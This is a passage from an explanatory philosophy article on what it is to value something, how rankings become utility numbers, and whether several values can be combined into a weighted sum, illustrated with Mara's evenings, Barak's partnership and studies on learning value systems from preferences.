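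Another advantage of dropping the belief is that Kubala's viewer counts as valuing his television show even though he sees nothing good in it. But the more of Scheffler's elements we drop, the closer valuing comes to being a feeling.

### Sentiments

In "Valuings as Sentiments", Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet argue that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it. They reject accounts that explain valuing as desire, belief, caring or a mixture of these. Philosophers usually understand a sentiment to be more lasting than an emotion. Someone who loves her brother does not feel love at every moment, but she tends to be glad when he does well, afraid when he is in danger and sad when he is away.

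Other philosophers had already suggested that valuing is a kind of feeling, but they usually had a single attitude in mind, such as caring. In the Canadian Philosophical Association's *Christine Tappolet to Deliver Prestigious Canadian Journal of Philosophy Lecture* (2025), Tappolet says that the two authors "don't reduce valuing to a single type of affective state". They hold that there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. Mara might love her brother and revere the music she plays, and these would be different ways of valuing and not different amounts of the same attitude. (Elizabeth Anderson had argued on other grounds that people value things in several ways.)

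This explains the first-aid course, because Mara has no sentiment about first aid. The account fits less well when a person has a sentiment that she rejects. Someone may still love a partner who treats her badly, and wish with all her heart that she didn't. The sentiment account implies that she values him, while the desire-to-desire account implies that she doesn't, because she wants to stop loving him. A defender of the sentiment account could say that she values him without judging him worthy of it, and Watson ended up accepting this gap between valuing something and judging it worthy. That is a fair reply, but on this account Mara also values smoking with her friends, however much she now disapproves of it, if her attachment to it is a lasting fondness and not only a craving for nicotine.

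People can also be wrong about their own sentiments. *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?* (2026, listed on PhilPeople) takes valuing to include at least some distinctive emotional dispositions. Its example is someone who wonders whether she values philosophy or is only doing it for the money. She might imagine having to give it up and predict how she would feel, but her prediction could be mistaken. If valuing is partly emotional, we can't find out what Mara values just by asking her in a cool moment which evening is most worthwhile.

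### Barak

Jahn and Beck think that most of this debate has missed a more basic disagreement. They describe Barak, who for years is a devoted partner to Abby. He works through their quarrels, shares her joys and disappointments, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Then his job wears him down, he loses touch with close friends, and his health gets worse. He starts to forget what Abby needs and is less moved by what happens to her. When they talk about it, he assures her that he still values their partnership. But he eventually becomes so depressed that he hardly responds to her at all. If someone asks, he still says sincerely that he values the partnership.

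Whether he is right depends on what valuing is. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface account, to value something is to have the characteristic dispositions to a sufficient degree. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. Someone who values a partnership is disposed to act, feel and deliberate in particular ways. On the layer account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. This state normally causes the dispositions, so they are evidence of valuing but not valuing itself.

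While the relationship is going well, Barak values it on both accounts. When he is severely depressed, he doesn't value it on the surface account, because he has lost almost all the dispositions. A layer theorist can take his sincere assertion as good evidence that the underlying state is still there, and conclude that he still values the relationship. The evidence for this is even better at the time of his talk with Abby, because he is still willing to make some effort. Surface theorists may disagree about whether he values it at that stage, because they may have different views on how many of the dispositions he needs or how strong they have to be.

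One might object that Barak never lost the dispositions. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, even though it won't break if someone drops it. Similarly, if a pill lifted Barak's depression and his warmth came back the same afternoon, it would be natural to say that the depression had only been hiding it. Jahn and Beck reply that Barak has lost the disposition to give Abby's needs special weight, though he may still have a second disposition, to give them special weight when he isn't depressed. They admit that it is debatable which dispositions are essential to valuing a partnership. If the second is enough, even a surface theorist can say that the depressed Barak values his partnership. They answer that the example doesn't need an illness, because Barak could instead be too broken by his life to respond as he used to.

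The accounts above don't divide neatly into surface and layer accounts. Lewis and Smith are most naturally read as layer theorists, since desires about desires and beliefs about reasons sound like underlying mental states. Scheffler objects that theories like Smith's leave out emotional vulnerability. But if those theories are layer accounts, their defenders can reply that valuing causes this vulnerability. They could also become surface theorists by treating beliefs and desires as nothing more than dispositions.

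Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* that to desire or value something is to match a certain profile of behaviour, experience and thought closely enough, much as an extravert matches the profile of extraversion. He doesn't think desiring and valuing are different in kind. Their profiles largely overlap, though valuing sounds more lasting and is more closely tied to intellectual endorsement. His example is a young neighbour, Ethan, who owned a new pickup truck and said he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan generally lived as though the truck mattered more than college, it makes little difference whether we say he wants the truck more, values it more or believes it is more important.

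A single column of numbers might be enough for Ethan. Mara's case is different because she has dispositions from two conflicting profiles, that of someone who wants to smoke and that of someone who values a visit to her brother. Schwitzgebel discusses a similar case, in which a dieter reaches for chocolate cake while telling himself that he shouldn't. Schwitzgebel prefers to say that the dieter has a mix of dispositions rather than two conflicting desires, and that there may be no plain answer to whether he wants the cake. If that is also true of Mara, then the 9 in her desire column and the 7 in her worth column both simplify one mixed pattern of dispositions.

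Jahn and Beck don't choose between the two accounts. They think the choice depends largely on what we want to use the concept of valuing for. Surface theorists can say that their account helps us anticipate how people will behave and makes it harder to excuse ourselves with fine words. Layer theorists can offer deeper explanations, in which the same underlying state accounts for many different reactions. But these purposes matter only to someone who values them. A person might adopt the surface account because it encourages honest self-examination, then discover on examining himself that, by its standard, he doesn't really value self-examination.

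Both accounts may be useful. If Abby wants to know whether she can rely on Barak this month, she needs to know his present dispositions. But if a friend has to decide on Barak's behalf whether to help him keep the partnership or let it end, it would be callous to consider only those dispositions, because he sincerely says that the partnership still matters to him, and he may well turn out to be right.

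### How much does she value it?

The 6 and the 7 in Mara's table are meant to record how much she values two evenings, so they make sense only if valuing comes in degrees. All five accounts allow this, but they differ on what varies in degree.

Desires have strengths, so desires about desires do too. But if valuing is "desiring to desire", it is unclear whether strongly wanting a mild interest in the violin is valuing it more than mildly wanting to be devoted to it. Beliefs raise a similar problem. Mara may be certain that practising is fairly worthwhile but only half convinced that the visit is much more worthwhile. A 7 could stand for either her confidence or how worthwhile she believes something is. A policy can give a desire "a certain, specified degree" of weight, in Bratman's words, but people rarely decide such things precisely. If Mara's policy is only that her brother counts for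 more than the violin, it ranks the two without specifying how much more he counts.

Sayre-McCord and Smith add that both beliefs and desires vary in stability. They imagine a mother who is equally confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian football. Next week's results could easily change her mind about the Swans, but practically nothing would change it about her son. Likewise, two people could both rate a visit to a brother at 7, but one would keep that rating for life while the other would change it after the brother's next irritating phone call.

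On Scheffler's account, and on the surface account generally, a person can also be a borderline case of valuing, which is different from valuing something a little. A man may clearly value his weekly card game, with all the feelings and plans that valuing involves, and still value it far less than his marriage. Barak, at the time of his talk with Abby, is a borderline case of someone who values a partnership very much. Assigning both men a middling number would hide this difference.

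Averaging the dispositions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we score from 0 to 1 how reliably a man acts, feels and deliberates like someone who values his partnership. One man gets 0.9 for action and deliberation but 0 for feeling. Another gets 0.6 for all three. Both average 0.6, but Jahn and Beck suggest that a man who lacks all the emotional dispositions may not value his partnership at all, whereas the second man seems to value his moderately. Sentiments also vary in strength, so Mara can love one brother more than another. It is less clear what it would mean for her to love her brother more than she reveres Bach.

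The table assumes that Mara would like to be rid of her craving, and it describes Barak when he is most depressed.

| Account of valuing | What Mara values | Whether Barak still values his partnership | Whether valuing has degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire to desire | The visit and the violin, if she wants to want them, but not smoking | Yes, if he wishes that he wanted to look after it | Yes, but it is unclear which desire's strength counts |
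| Belief that it is worthwhile | The visit most, with the violin close behind | Yes, if his assertion is true to his beliefs | Yes, in how worthwhile she believes it is, though her confidence varies too |
| Policy of treating a desire as a reason | Whatever she desires and has decided to count in her plans | Probably not, since he no longer gives Abby's needs any weight | Yes, if the policy sets weights |
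| Belief, emotion and readiness to see reasons | The visit and the violin, and perhaps the violin more if she cares about it more | No, or at most as a borderline case | Yes, but the elements can vary separately |
| Sentiment | Whatever she has a lasting feeling for, possibly including smoking with her friends | Yes, if depression has only hidden his love, and no if it has ended it | Yes within one type of sentiment, but perhaps not across types |

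## When can a ranking be turned into numbers?

On any of these accounts of valuing, Mara can rank some evenings above others, and the mathematics requires only a ranking to start. For now, "her preferences" will mean her ranking of evenings by worth.

### Scoring by counting

For a finite list of options, a utility function exists whenever the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, of any two options, one is higher or the two are level. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. We can then score each option by counting the options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. Mara's visit to her brother scores 3, the violin 2 and smoking 1. If we add a film that she ranks level with the violin, the visit scores 4, the violin and the film 3 each, and smoking 1.

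This method works for any two options x and y. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's score is no lower than y's. If x and y are level, neither score is lower than the other, so the scores are equal. If x is better than y, x's score is higher, because x's count includes x itself and y's does not. Every pair falls under one of these cases because the ranking is complete.

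The proof needs both conditions. If Mara preferred the visit to the violin, the violin to smoking, and smoking to the visit, each evening would score 2, as though she ranked all three equally. And if she had no ranking between the visit and the violin, which some philosophers think often happens, the count could give them the same score even though she does not regard them as equally good.

These scores are merely ordinal, meaning they give the order of the options and don't count units of worth. Chang (1997) says in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* that many philosophers resist numerical representation because they think it turns value into a quantity of something, but we can number the items on any ranked list without having a unit to measure them by. Chang's example of an ordinal scale is the scratch test for minerals, on which one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the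 other and not vice versa. The test puts diamond above ruby and ruby above sandstone, but it doesn't show that diamond is much harder than sandstone. Chang thinks hardly any values are merely ordinal, since we ordinarily speak of things as a little better or much better. Mara would say the visit is only slightly better than the violin, but the scores 3, 2 and 1 don't show that.

### The money pump

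The best-known argument for transitivity is that anyone with cyclic preferences will pay to end up where she started. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, in which a Mr. S. has cyclic preferences among three academic posts. In Johan Gustafsson's version, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean charges the professor $20 for each swap of contracts. After three swaps the professor has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

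Such a circle can arise naturally. Gustafsson describes someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when she can't taste a difference. But she can tell one lump from three and likes the sweeter cup. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

Suppose Mara's preferences are cyclic in the way described above and she has set the evening aside for her brother. A trader offers to swap the visit for smoking, then smoking for the violin, and then, for one pound, the violin for the visit. If she looks at each offer separately, she accepts all three and pays a pound for the visit she started with. But if she knows all three offers in advance, she can predict that she would accept the last one, so taking the violin would mean ending up with the visit and a pound less. She prefers smoking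 to that, so she stops after the first swap and pays nothing.

Gustafsson answers with a trader who asks for the money first. Mara can pay him a pound now to keep the visit and end the bargaining. If she refuses, he will offer her the violin in exchange for the visit, and if she refuses that, he will offer her smoking. Mara reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take smoking, because she prefers it to the visit. Refusing the violin would therefore leave her with smoking, and she prefers the violin, so she would take it. Refusing to pay would then leave her with the violin, and she would rather have the visit, even at the cost of a pound. Her foresight leads her to pay, although she could have kept the visit for nothing by refusing all three offers.

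She might object that a visit she has paid for needlessly is a different outcome from a visit that costs a pound, and that it is worse than the violin. Gustafsson replies that if people may redescribe outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices could count against anyone's rationality. He would allow the distinction only if a rational person could care about it, and he argues that no rational person could. That claim is open to dispute, since some people seem to resent paying for what they could have had free.

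A ranking can also fail to be transitive because of ties. If Mara ranks the visit and the violin equally, and the violin and smoking equally, but prefers the visit to smoking, she has no reason to refuse to swap the visit for the violin and then the violin for smoking, but no reason to accept either swap. A trader can tempt her by adding a penny to each, and still profit if she would pay more than twopence to get back from smoking to the visit.

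It is less clear what the argument proves about values. A trader can exploit circular preferences only if they govern what a person does. If Mara's judgements of worth went in a circle but her cravings determined her choices, nobody could make money from the circle. She would still have a problem choosing among all three evenings, because she would judge each one worse than one of the others, and so none of them best.

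### Finding the distances

As we saw with Mara's coin toss, the order of the three evenings doesn't determine how to rank a gamble. If the visit, the violin and smoking score 2, 1 and 0, an even chance of the visit or smoking is exactly as good as the violin. If they score 100, 1 and 0, the order is the same but the gamble is far better than the violin.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started instead from a ranking that covers gambles as well as evenings. The modern form of their theorem has four conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also satisfy independence: if Mara prefers one thing to another, she still prefers it when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with some third thing. For example, if she prefers the visit to the violin, she must prefer "heads the visit, tails a film" to "heads the violin, tails a film". This seems reasonable, because on tails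 she gets the film either way. The last condition is continuity. If Mara ranks the visit above the violin and the violin above smoking, then some gamble with the visit and smoking as its possible outcomes must be better than the violin, and another must be worse.

These conditions guarantee that exactly one chance of the visit makes Mara indifferent between the violin and a gamble that gives her either the visit or smoking. Independence means that she likes the gamble better as the chance of the visit rises. Continuity means that the gamble can't go from worse than the violin to better without being level with it somewhere in between. If she is indifferent at 80%, and we score the visit 1 and smoking 0, the violin scores 0.8. On the scale of her table, where the visit has 7, the violin should have 5.6 instead of 6.

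The same method works for options outside this range. If Mara ranks a concert above the visit, and ranks an even chance of the concert or smoking equal to the visit, then the concert scores 2.

So far we have only defined some scores, but by the theorem their averages also rank every other gamble correctly. Take a ticket with a 50% chance of the violin, a 30% chance of the visit and a 20% chance of smoking. Mara ranks the violin level with a gamble that has an 80% chance of the visit and a 20% chance of smoking, so by independence we can put that gamble in the violin's place without changing the ticket's rank. The ticket now leads only to the visit or smoking, and the total chance of the visit is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. This is also the ticket's expected utility, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7. We can reduce any gamble among the three evenings to a single chance of the visit in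 this way, and Mara prefers higher chances to lower ones. So if her ranking meets the four conditions, expected utility describes it even if she doesn't care about averages or know how to calculate them.

Only the choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Let u be the scores we found, and let v be any other scores whose averages rank Mara's gambles correctly. The violin and the 80% gamble must be level under v, so v(violin) = 0.8 × v(visit) + 0.2 × v(smoking). By the same reasoning, v(x) = u(x) × v(visit) + (1 − u(x)) × v(smoking) for every option x. Rearranging gives v(x) = a × u(x) + b, where a is the positive number v(visit) − v(smoking) and b is v(smoking). Any two scales therefore differ only in their unit and their zero, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. On every scale, the step from smoking up to the violin is four times the step from the violin up to the visit.

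Because the zero is arbitrary, none of these scales can show that one evening is twice as good as another. Chang points out that the number of lives an act saves does have a natural zero, but it is hard to say what would have zero beauty.

Mara may also be unable to tell whether she is indifferent at 80% or at 78%. Ramsey declined to work out his own version of the method in full detail because that would be like calculating to "seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley (2004) quotes this remark in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* and complains that decision theorists rarely distinguish justifying their claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like from measuring how strong a person's beliefs and desires are. The money pump is meant to justify a condition on preferences, whereas the question about the 80% gamble measures the strength of a desire, and a person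 could answer it without being able to say why her preferences ought to be transitive.

In all these gambles somebody has told Mara the chances. In 1954 Leonard Savage removed that assumption. His agent ranks acts, each of which has a definite consequence in every state the world might be in. Travelling across town, for instance, leads to an evening with Mara's brother if he is at home and to a wasted trip if he is out. Savage proved that a ranking of acts that meets his conditions determines a unique probability for every event, as well as utilities that are fixed except for their unit and zero. Roughly, if Mara would rather win a prize if her brother is at home than win it if a coin lands heads, her credence that he is at home is above one half. (Richard Jeffrey later proposed a theory that assigns desirabilities to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does.)

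### When one value always comes first

If there are infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, points out that a finance textbook by Fama and Miller gets this wrong. In the standard counterexample, from Debreu's (1954) *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*, one value has absolute priority over another.

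Suppose Mara spends x hours of an evening with her brother and y hours practicing the violin, where x and y can each be any number from 0 to 1. Of two evenings, she always prefers the one with more time with her brother, however small the difference, and she considers the violin only when the time with him is the same. She would therefore choose one extra second with him over a whole hour of practice. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, which uses the second letter to order words only when the first letters match. The ranking is complete and transitive.

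Suppose that some function u represents this ranking, with a real number u(x, y) for each evening. For every x, the evening (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). The gap between them on the number line contains at least one fraction, so we can pick one and call it r(x). If x′ is a longer time with her brother than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the gap for x′ lies entirely above the gap for x, and r(x′) is greater than r(x). Each possible value of x would therefore have its own fraction. But we can arrange all the fractions in one endless list, whereas Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every real number between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions for every x to have its own, so u can't exist.

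The problem arises because time varies continuously. If Mara counts only whole minutes, up to sixty of each activity, we can score an evening by multiplying the minutes with her brother by 61 and adding the minutes of violin practice. One more minute with him adds 61 points, while practice can add at most 60. Some rankings over a continuous range of options can also be represented by numbers. Debreu gave conditions under which a utility function exists, and the important one is that the ranking has no sudden jumps, meaning that if one option is better than another, any option close enough to the first is also better than the second. Mara's ranking breaks this condition. If two evenings give her the same time with her brother, she ranks the one with an hour of practice above the one with half an hour, but taking a split second with him away from the first evening reverses the order.

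We could also give each of Mara's evenings two numbers and compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. This preserves the whole ranking, but it no longer puts the evenings on a single scale. Varma adds that some rankings can't be represented even by giving each option an endless list of numbers.

With gambles, absolute priority can make cardinal measurement impossible even when there are only three outcomes. Suppose that in the best outcome Mara's brother is safe and she has a new violin, in the next best he is safe and she has her old one, and in the worst he dies. If a new violin is not worth even the smallest risk to his life to her, then no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. The scores 2, 1 and 0 still rank the outcomes correctly, but any score below 2 for the middle outcome would imply that she should accept some small risk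 of his death for the new violin.

Mara's ranking violates continuity, the hardest of the four conditions to defend. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives money pumps for the other three, but for continuity it gives only an argument that is close to a money pump, so it is not obvious that Mara is irrational. It may be more doubtful that she really has this ranking, since people who say such things still drive their relatives to the shops, accepting a small risk to them for a minor benefit.

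### What do the numbers measure?

Suppose Mara meets all four conditions and the violin scores 0.8. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, distinguishes two views of such numbers. Constructivists take preferences as basic and use the numbers to summarise their pattern. Realists think the numbers represent something in the mind that helps to cause the preferences. Elliott mainly discusses credences, but the same disagreement arises about utilities. For a constructivist, 0.8 records Mara's indifference at 80%, while a realist thinks she is indifferent there partly because of how much she already values or desires the violin.

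Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* raises a difficulty for realists. Preferences that fit expected utility theory also fit a theory on which the agent's degrees of belief don't obey the laws of probability, so we can't rule out the second theory without assuming that she maximises expected utility. In a version that Elliott sets out, we multiply each probability by nine and add one, so certainty becomes 10 and impossibility 1. To evaluate a gamble, we now multiply each utility by the new degree of belief, subtract the utility, and add up the results. The 80% chance of the visit becomes 8.2 and the 20% chance of smoking becomes 2.8. The gamble is then worth (8.2 × 1 − 1) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 7.2, and the violin for certain is worth 10 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 7.2. Mara is still indifferent, and the two theories agree about every other gamble too.

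Elliott thinks a realist can accept this, because the two theories describe the same state of mind in different notation. He compares credences with lengths. We normally add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, but we could represent a rod of 2 metres by 10² and one of 3 metres by 10³, and multiply instead. This would change how we write the laws of physics, but not the rods themselves. This seems a good answer to Zynda's example, since we shouldn't expect to find a 0.8 in Mara's head any more than a 2 in the rod.

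A harder problem for inferring people's states of mind from their preferences is that two people can rank every possible bet alike but differ in what they believe and care about. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 50% chance that her brother is at home, and she values any prize equally whether he is at home or out. A second woman is 80% sure that he is at home. She values any prize 0.625 times as much as Mara does if he is at home, and 2.5 times as much if he is out. A prize that Mara scores at 1, payable only if he is at home, is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to her and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 to the other woman. If it is payable only if he is out, it is worth 0.5 to Mara and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 to the other woman. The two women therefore rank all bets alike. Savage's theorem gives them the same probabilities and utilities, because his framework doesn't allow the value of a prize to depend on the state of the world.

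Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue more generally that we can represent a thing as something it is not. We can represent a cash machine as a bank teller who never tires, for example, because it behaves like one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes has preferences that meet a theorem's conditions. A blow to the head then gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires without changing his preferences. He now strongly desires to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, because it derives them only from his preferences.

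One might object that nobody could be in such a state, because having Moriarty's desires partly consists in preferring what he prefers. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an additional assumption, which the theorem doesn't supply. They doubt it because of weakness of will. If Mara's preferences are her dispositions to choose, and she smokes against her better judgement, her utility for smoking has to be the highest of the three. Jeffrey suggested that a dieter who gives in to a treat does prefer it, but also prefers not to have that preference. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, an earlier version of their paper, Meacham and Weisberg object that utility then includes every impulse strong enough to move the dieter, so it "no longer captures what is of value to the agent".

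A constructivist could reply that "utility" is a technical term and that he may define it as whatever number the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg agree, but then anyone who has utilities maximises expected utility by definition, so advising her to do so is pointless. The definition also gives us no reason to think these numbers are the degrees of desire or value we wanted to know about.

Asking Mara to rank evenings by worth avoids the problem about weakness of will, but the 0.8 still may not measure how much she values the violin. Perhaps she thinks the violin is exactly halfway between smoking and the visit, but hates leaving a good evening to chance, and so would give up the violin only for an 80% chance of the visit. She meets all four conditions as long as she ranks all gambles as though the violin's score were 0.8. Her scores would then combine the distances in worth between evenings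 with her caution about risk. The theorem would give the same scores to someone who has no such dislike of risk and is indifferent at 80% because they place the violin four fifths of the way up, and that person's scores would measure distances in worth alone.

Mara can understand the question of whether the step from smoking to the violin is bigger than the step from the violin to the visit, although some theorists would deny that "halfway in worth" means anything apart from choices between gambles. She might even answer it without thinking about chances. If she can, her answer is evidence about her values that the theorem didn't use.

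Elliott (2015) is less pessimistic about the theorems than Meacham and Weisberg. In *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality*, he defends the idea that they can help explain what credences and utilities are. He concedes that the usual theorems describe highly idealised agents, and in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* he offers a theorem for people more like us. But even a better theorem would be about preferences, and someone would still have to argue that Mara's preferences depend on her values in the way its formula suggests. Meacham and Weisberg think this is partly a question for psychology. If Mara compared the evenings directly and also put the violin about four fifths of the way up, that would be some reason to believe that 0.8 measures how much she values it. If she put it halfway, we would have to find out whether she was being cautious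 about the gamble or had misjudged the distances.

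## How can several values be combined into a single rating?

The 0.8 rates an evening with the violin as a whole, but Mara may value different evenings for different reasons. Practising is good for her music, and visiting her brother is good for her family. Suppose she scores each evening on each value separately. Practising gets 10 for music and 0 for family, and the visit gets 0 for music and 8 for family.

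The usual way to combine her scores into an overall rating is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. If both weights are 0.5, the violin gets 5 and the visit 4. If music has a weight of 0.4 and family 0.6, the violin gets 4 and the visit 4.8. The two evenings tie when music has a weight of 4/9 and family 5/9.

### Groundings and value systems

Computer scientists who want software to act on people's values have named the parts of this calculation. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, treat a value as a label, such as "music", defined by a ranking of the options according to how well they fit that value. An alignment function represents this ranking by numbers. A grounding is the set of rankings for all the values, and a grounding function gives each option its number for every value. Mara's grounding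 function gives (10, 0) for the violin and (0, 8) for the visit.

They define her value system as her overall ranking of the options, derived from the grounding. A value system function represents that ranking by giving each option one number, calculated by applying an aggregation function to the option's separate scores. This notion of a value system is thin, because it ignores differences in weights that don't change the ranking. If the visit and the violin are the only two options, someone who gives music a weight of 0.1 and someone who gives it 0.4 have the same value system, since both rank the visit above the violin.

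The aggregation function could multiply the scores, or use the music score only to break ties in the family score, but the researchers choose weighted sums, with positive weights that add up to 1, because they are simple and easy to interpret. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from the scores instead of the rankings and also use weighted sums, but they admit that this limits the value systems an agent can have. For example, no value can have absolute priority, because a large enough gain in another value can always make up for a loss in it.

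### What a weight means

The 2026 paper gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency (time) and −2.0 for sustainability (fuel), while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency is "twice as important", with weights of 2 and 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though it is slower and speed is supposed to matter most to her.

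Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units. Suppose we measure time in units a tenth as long. The efficiency scores become −18 and −21, the totals become −38 and −43.2, and the city route now ranks first, although neither the driver nor the roads have changed. To restore the original ranking, we would have to divide the weight on efficiency by ten.

Likewise, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 don't show that Mara cares more about family than about music. If she marked music out of 100, the violin would score 100, and she would need weights of 0.04 and 0.6 to reach the same totals. Once she has fixed both scales, the weights give an exchange rate: one point of family is worth one and a half points of music. (The zero of each scale is still arbitrary.)

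One way to set the scales is to give the worst available evening 0 and the best 10 on each value. A weight then measures how much Mara cares about the difference between the worst and the best. But if an orchestra invites her to play, the best available evening for music becomes much better than a night of practice. The weight on music has to go up, even though she values music no more than before.

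The size of the scores also matters, not just the order in which they put the evenings on each value. Suppose Mara's cousins ask her to sing carols, which she ranks below both the visit and the violin. The carols fall between the other two on both music and family. If they score 3 for music and 2 for family, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give them 2.4, which correctly puts them last. If they score 3 and 6, the order on each value is the same, but no weights reproduce Mara's ranking. The visit beats the violin only if the weight on music is below 4/9 (about 0.44), and the violin beats the carols only if it is above 6/13 (about 0.46). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a similar example in the supplement to their 2025 paper.

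### Learning the weights from choices

If an agent's choices follow a weighted sum, an observer can sometimes work out the weights. The 2026 paper on agents tests this in a simulated high-rise fire. The simulated firefighters value professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible at any risk. The researchers gave different firefighters different weights. For each value, they trained a neural network to score actions on that value, using 10,000 comparisons between sequences of actions. Then they searched for the weights that would lead to each firefighter's behaviour. For a firefighter with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they found 0.201 and 0.800. In every case, the learned ratings agreed with the firefighter's own on over 99% of random comparisons.

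A second simulation used Shanghai's road network and the values of sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the method found about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Both sets of weights led to the same choice of routes because the faster roads also tended to save fuel. A driver who cared only about time and comfort therefore drove just like one who also cared somewhat about fuel. The two sets of weights disagreed about some routes that neither driver would have chosen, but they agreed on 95% of random comparisons.

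Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, simulated two societies whose members weighted values differently, and their method reproduced 96.8% and 90.8% of the members' preferences. But in all these simulations, the researchers built the agents to follow weighted sums. The results show that the methods work on such agents, but they are not evidence that people combine values this way.

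The 2025 paper uses real choices from a Swiss survey, in which 388 travellers each chose nine times between two train journeys that differed in duration, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the travellers' values were saving time, saving money and comfort, and counted a journey as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter interval. A single set of weights for everyone agreed with 80.7% of the choices and gave almost all the weight to comfort. This may be an artefact, because in 28% of the comparisons neither journey was better on both changes and interval, so the model could assign whatever comfort scores best fitted the choices.

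With three groups of travellers, each with its own weights, the agreement rose to 84.5%. One group cared mostly about comfort (about 262 people), one about time (88) and one about cost (38). Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group. The method hadn't used anyone's trip purpose, so this is some evidence that the weights reflect something real about the travellers.

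The researchers also tried fitting the scores on each value first and then finding a single set of weights. Like the earlier scores, these put the journeys in the right order on every value, but agreement with the travellers' choices fell to 75%. So the problem in the carols example also arises in real data. A model that didn't have to use the three values matched about 96% of the choices, and the researchers conclude that the travellers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. That may be right, though a flexible model can also fit chance patterns in the data. And since nobody had asked the travellers what they valued, the researchers may have added up the wrong values.

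### When is it legitimate to add?

Adding up scores requires the values to be independent in a particular way. If two evenings have the same score on one value, which evening Mara ranks higher must not depend on what that score is. Weighted sums always meet this condition, because the shared score adds the same amount to both totals.

Mara's ranking might not meet it. Suppose she also values rest. She would rather play than rest when her brother is with her, because he loves to hear her, but she would rather rest when she is alone. The two evenings with her brother have the same score for family, and so do the two evenings alone, but she ranks playing and resting differently in each pair. No weights can reproduce this, because how much music matters to her depends on whether family is there to hear it.

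Debreu proved in 1960 that the condition is also sufficient when there are three or more values that all make a difference, provided that it holds for every group of values and that the ranking is complete, transitive and without sudden jumps. Each value can then be scored so that the sum of the scores represents the ranking. These scores may differ from the ones Mara began with, because a fourth hour of practice might add less than the first. With only two values, the condition is too weak to guarantee such scores, because it requires little more than that a gain in either value is always an improvement.

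Gambles provide a sharper test of whether two values can be combined in a weighted sum. Suppose an evening when Mara plays the violin for her brother scores 10 for music and 8 for family, and a wasted evening scores 0 for both. One ticket gives her an even chance of playing for him or wasting the evening. Another gives her an even chance of practising alone or visiting him without the violin. With weights of 0.4 for music and 0.6 for family, the first ticket is worth (8.8 + 0) / 2 = 4.4 and the second (4 + 4.8) / 2 = 4.4. The tickets are equal under any other weights too, so if Mara's overall utility is a weighted sum of these scores, she must be indifferent between them.

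But she might prefer the second, because it guarantees her something good. Or she might prefer the first, because music is worth far more to her when her brother hears it. If she rates playing for him at 12 instead of 8.8, the first ticket is worth 6. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, give equal weight to preferences based on different values and average them, but acknowledge in a footnote that preferences might not be additive.

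### Harsanyi's theorem for one person

In 1955 John Harsanyi published a theorem about how a society's ranking must relate to its members' rankings. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) also applies it to "a single individual's competing interests". Applied to Mara, the theorem has three premises. First, her overall ranking of gambles meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Second, her ranking of gambles by each value alone also meets them, and her scores for that value are the utilities that represent the ranking, so an even chance of 10 or 0 for music is exactly as good for music as a certain 5. Third, if two gambles are equally good on every value, they are equally good overall. Given these premises, her overall utility is a weighted sum of the scores, plus a constant. If a gamble that is better on one value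 and no worse on the others is also always better overall, all the weights are positive.

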